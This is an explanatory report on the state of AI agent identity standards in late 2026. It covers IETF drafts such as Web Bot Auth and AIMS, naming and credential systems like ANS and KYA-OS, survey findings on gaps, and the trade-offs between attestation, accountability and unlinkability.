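Two agent drafts moved from individual drafts to working-group documents in the second half of 2026. In August, a working-group document replaced the individual Web Bot Auth draft by Meunier and Major, and its first version, the IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026), followed in September. The other draft, Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), arranges existing standards into a stack for agents and defines no new protocol. It was still a personal draft when Lombardo, one of its authors, wrote about it in mid-2026. By December, *Do We Need New Protocols,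 or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026) linked to it as a document of WIMSE, the IETF's working group on identity for programs that run across several systems. *WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents* (Ni and Liu, 2026) had proposed independent identities for agents on the same foundation, but it was an individual draft from Huawei.

| Draft | Latest version | Adopted by a working group | State in December 2026 |
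|---|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | 00, September 2026 | Yes | Current |
| AIMS | Group version, late 2026 | Yes | Current |
| ARC (message format and cryptography) | 01, 2 March 2026 | Yes | Abandoned 22 July, expired 3 September |
| ACT (message format) | 01, 13 February 2026 | Not as of February | Due to expire 17 August |
| Anonymous Bot Authentication | 01, July 2026 | No | Valid until 20 January 2027 |
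| Attestation token profile for agents | February 2026 | No | Due to expire 20 August |
| Prove-Transform-Verify | 5 April 2026 | No | Expired 7 October |
| WIMSE Applicability for AI Agents | 02, 28 February 2026 | No | Due to expire 1 September |
| Direct Anonymous Attestation for the IETF's architecture | March 2026 | Yes | Expired in September, during final review |

Schlesinger and colleagues' February version of ACT's cryptography had the same expiry date as the message format. A March revision would have expired by early October unless they renewed it.

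A document can expire without having been rejected. Its authors can post a new version at any time, and anyone may still build from the old one. But nobody is committed to correcting the expired text, and programs that two companies build from different versions may be unable to communicate.

Adoption does not guarantee a standard either. According to the IETF's *Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (2025), the Privacy Pass group adopted ARC on 22 October 2025, on condition that a panel of cryptographers approve it before the group finished its final review. The group abandoned it nine months later. Anonymous Bot Authentication is further from becoming a standard, because Rescorla and Barnes submitted it as an informational document, which only describes a design. Even if the IETF published it unchanged, it would not be a standard.

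The two adopted agent drafts that are still current, Web Bot Auth and AIMS, both give the agent a name. ARC and Direct Anonymous Attestation, which hide the client, also had working groups behind them, but ARC was dropped and the Direct Anonymous Attestation draft has lapsed. This does not show that the IETF prefers names, because the group that dropped ARC plans to work on alternatives, according to the draft's record. ACT is an obvious candidate. For now, though, builders will find no maintained specification for keeping agents anonymous.

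### What the November 2026 meeting discussed

Agent identity came up repeatedly at the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco, according to Flanagan. The OAuth and WIMSE groups discussed in a joint session whether an OAuth client ID identifies a piece of software or one running copy of it. This question becomes harder when agents create sub-agents.

Another session, Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT), was a "birds of a feather" meeting, which the IETF holds to find out whether enough people want to work on a subject. Traceability would help settle disputes, but it could also create the record that the traveller least wants anyone to have. Flanagan expects that deciding what information to send will be at least as hard as developing the mechanisms to send it.

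The number of competing proposals is a problem. Flanagan found two independent proposals named AAuth. Dick Hardt's is now an input to work at the OpenID Foundation, while Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's would extend OAuth. Builders will have to ask which one a supplier means when it promises AAuth support.

Flanagan also separates the functions that an authorisation system for agents needs. Identity is one function, and evidence about the agent's operating environment belongs to another, which informs the decision to allow an action. An attestation report provides this kind of evidence, so the airline could use such reports only for the requests that need them.

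### What agent identity systems now include

Several organisations are building identity systems that agents could use soon. They have mostly started with names and permissions.

**Web Bot Auth** does not require attestation, and it hides a customer's identity only while the AI company signs every customer's requests with the same key. According to sysdesign-wiki's summary, Cloudflare intends these signatures for the small number of high-volume crawlers whose operators don't mind them being recognised, and anonymous credentials for other traffic.

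**Agent Name Service** (ANS) connects an agent to an internet domain. According to ANS's *Verifiable identity for AI agents*, another agent can check that a name such as "ans://v1.0.0.payments.example.com" belongs to the domain, that its registration is current and that the agent holds the right key. A public log records registrations. Developers can already run a reference implementation and use software kits in Go, Rust and Java, but the specifications are drafts. The name includes a version number, but the checks establish only that the domain's owner registered that version. The owner could run different software under the same name. A fixed public name also makes it easy for two services to recognise that they are dealing with the same agent.

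**KYA-OS**, short for Know Your Agent Operating System, comes from the identity company Vouched, which donated it to an industry foundation in March 2026. The Decentralized Identity Foundation's *DIF and Vouched Advance Agentic Identity with KYA-OS* (2026) describes three levels of conformance:

- Level 1 accepts identifiers that companies already use, such as those from OpenID Connect, a common sign-in standard.
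- Level 2 adds decentralised identifiers, which don't depend on one central registry, and signed delegation credentials that an issuer can revoke.
- Level 3 adds management of agents over their whole life and audit records that nobody can alter.

As the foundation describes them, none of these levels calls for attestation or unlinkability. In early demonstrations, agents bought goods while the seller verified which agent was acting, what it was allowed to do and who the human buyer was. These checks would suit the final purchase of a ticket but would reveal far too much during the search.

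**NIST** is at an earlier stage. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence has published the concept paper on software and agent identity by Booth, Fisher and colleagues. Otsuka and colleagues consider the paper's direction sound but find no guidance in it that anyone could implement. In February 2026, NIST's centre for AI standards started a separate AI Agent Standards Initiative. US companies often follow NIST's guidance voluntarily, so its eventual position on attestation could matter more than any IETF draft.

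| System | Requires attestation | Offers unlinkability |
|---|---|---|
| Web Bot Auth | No | No; users can hide behind a shared company key |
| Agent Name Service | No | No |
| KYA-OS | No | No |
| AIMS | Partly: it suggests SPIFFE, whose servers check a program before naming it | No |
| NIST's concept paper | Sets no requirements yet | Sets no requirements yet |

Builders can add attestation to these systems later. An agent could send a hardware report with its KYA-OS credential, and a log like the one in ANS could also hold the approved measurement for each version. Unlinkability is much harder to add later, because once airlines and hotels have organised their records, blocklists and fraud checks around an agent's permanent name, they will have little reason to accept a client without one.

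### What two surveys found missing

Otsuka and colleagues searched academic papers, standards, regulations and industry material, including vendors' white papers. They favoured work from 2024 to 2026 and reviewed about 80 sources. They give their search terms but no rule for deciding which results to keep, so another team might have chosen rather different sources.

They then assessed ten standards and policy documents. Only workload identity, in the form of WIMSE and SPIFFE, earned the verdict "available", and it leaves authorisation to other systems. SAML, an older sign-in standard, failed because it assumes a person at a browser. AIMS received "partial" in April 2026, when its authors had not yet written the security sections. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that five gaps remain:

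- checking that an agent's action matches what its user meant;
- holding someone accountable when one agent delegates to another;
- protecting the integrity of an agent's identity;
- making the governance of agents visible and enforceable;
- keeping identity systems sustainable to operate.

Forough and colleagues used stricter rules. They began with a set of known papers, followed citations backwards and forwards, and added keyword searches. Their main analysis included only work in which a TEE was central and which was described in enough detail to classify. They called a system "directly agentic" only if it protected an agent's tool use, workflow, lasting memory or coordination with other agents. They classed research on protecting single model calls as partly transferable. This distinction is a useful safeguard because much of the evidence comes from such research.

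They judge several hardware components mature enough for targeted use but find no established framework that combines them into a secure system for agents. They identify six open problems: attesting chains of agents, isolating memory, building TEE evidence into agent protocols, preventing leaks through timing and similar signals while a model generates text, reducing the slowdown on GPUs, and fitting the evidence to EU rules on AI and on digital resilience in finance.

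Both surveys identify chains of agents as a problem, and because they approached it from different directions, their agreement is fairly strong evidence that the problem is real. However, unlinkability, which protects against tracking, is missing from both Otsuka and colleagues' five gaps and the nine security goals that Forough and colleagues used to classify systems. Forough and colleagues also excluded purely cryptographic methods, so they could not have evaluated anonymous credentials. A builder who addressed everything on both lists could still produce a secure and accountable agent whose bookings can all be traced to one person.

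Otsuka and colleagues consider the remaining gaps structural and call for foundational research, while Lombardo, an identity specialist at AWS, thinks most of the necessary standards already exist and that the industry has "an assembly gap". They are partly talking about different things. Lombardo is probably right about a company that runs agents on its own systems, since both sides regard authentication as the mature part. But Lombardo also lists missing pieces, such as a way to get a person's approval in the middle of a task and a way to carry permission tokens from one organisation to another. The airline needs both, and combining existing standards will not make a named credential unlinkable.

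### What holds adoption back

**Missing reference values** are the main obstacle for outsiders trying to verify an attestation, because someone has to produce and vouch for new values at every release. A company checking its own servers already has these values, which helps explain why TEEs have spread inside companies first.

**Website operators want to know who their clients are.** If they accept anonymous credentials, they give up some control over whom they block or bill. The operator of a busy site with an abuse problem may accept this if the alternative is to refuse all agents, but a shop owner worried about payment fraud will probably prefer the kind of check in the KYA-OS demonstrations.

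Otsuka and colleagues report that many organisations still run their agents on shared API keys or on credentials that belong to people. An operator that cannot tell its agents apart cannot vouch for a particular one, anonymously or otherwise. Fixing this will take a while because companies have so many identities to manage. An analysis of 27 million non-human identities in companies, such as those of programs and services, found 144 for every human identity.

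The other difficulty is that the issuer of ACT credentials and the site that accepts them must share a private key, as Schlesinger and Meunier acknowledge. Many sites would therefore probably leave handling the credentials to a company such as Cloudflare, which would give a few large companies still more say over which agents can use the web.

The AI company pays for TEEs, audits and reproducible builds, but the airline gets the assurance and the traveller gets the privacy. Web Bot Auth costs the AI company very little and may give its agents access to sites that would otherwise turn them away, so it's not surprising that this method is ahead.

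Banks and hospitals are likely to pay for attestation before airlines do, because they answer to regulators for the data their agents handle. The airline could give AI companies a reason to pay by opening stored profiles only to attested agents. Anonymous credentials have no obvious buyer. Few travellers will know that two companies matched their agent's visits, so they are unlikely to choose an AI company because it prevents this.
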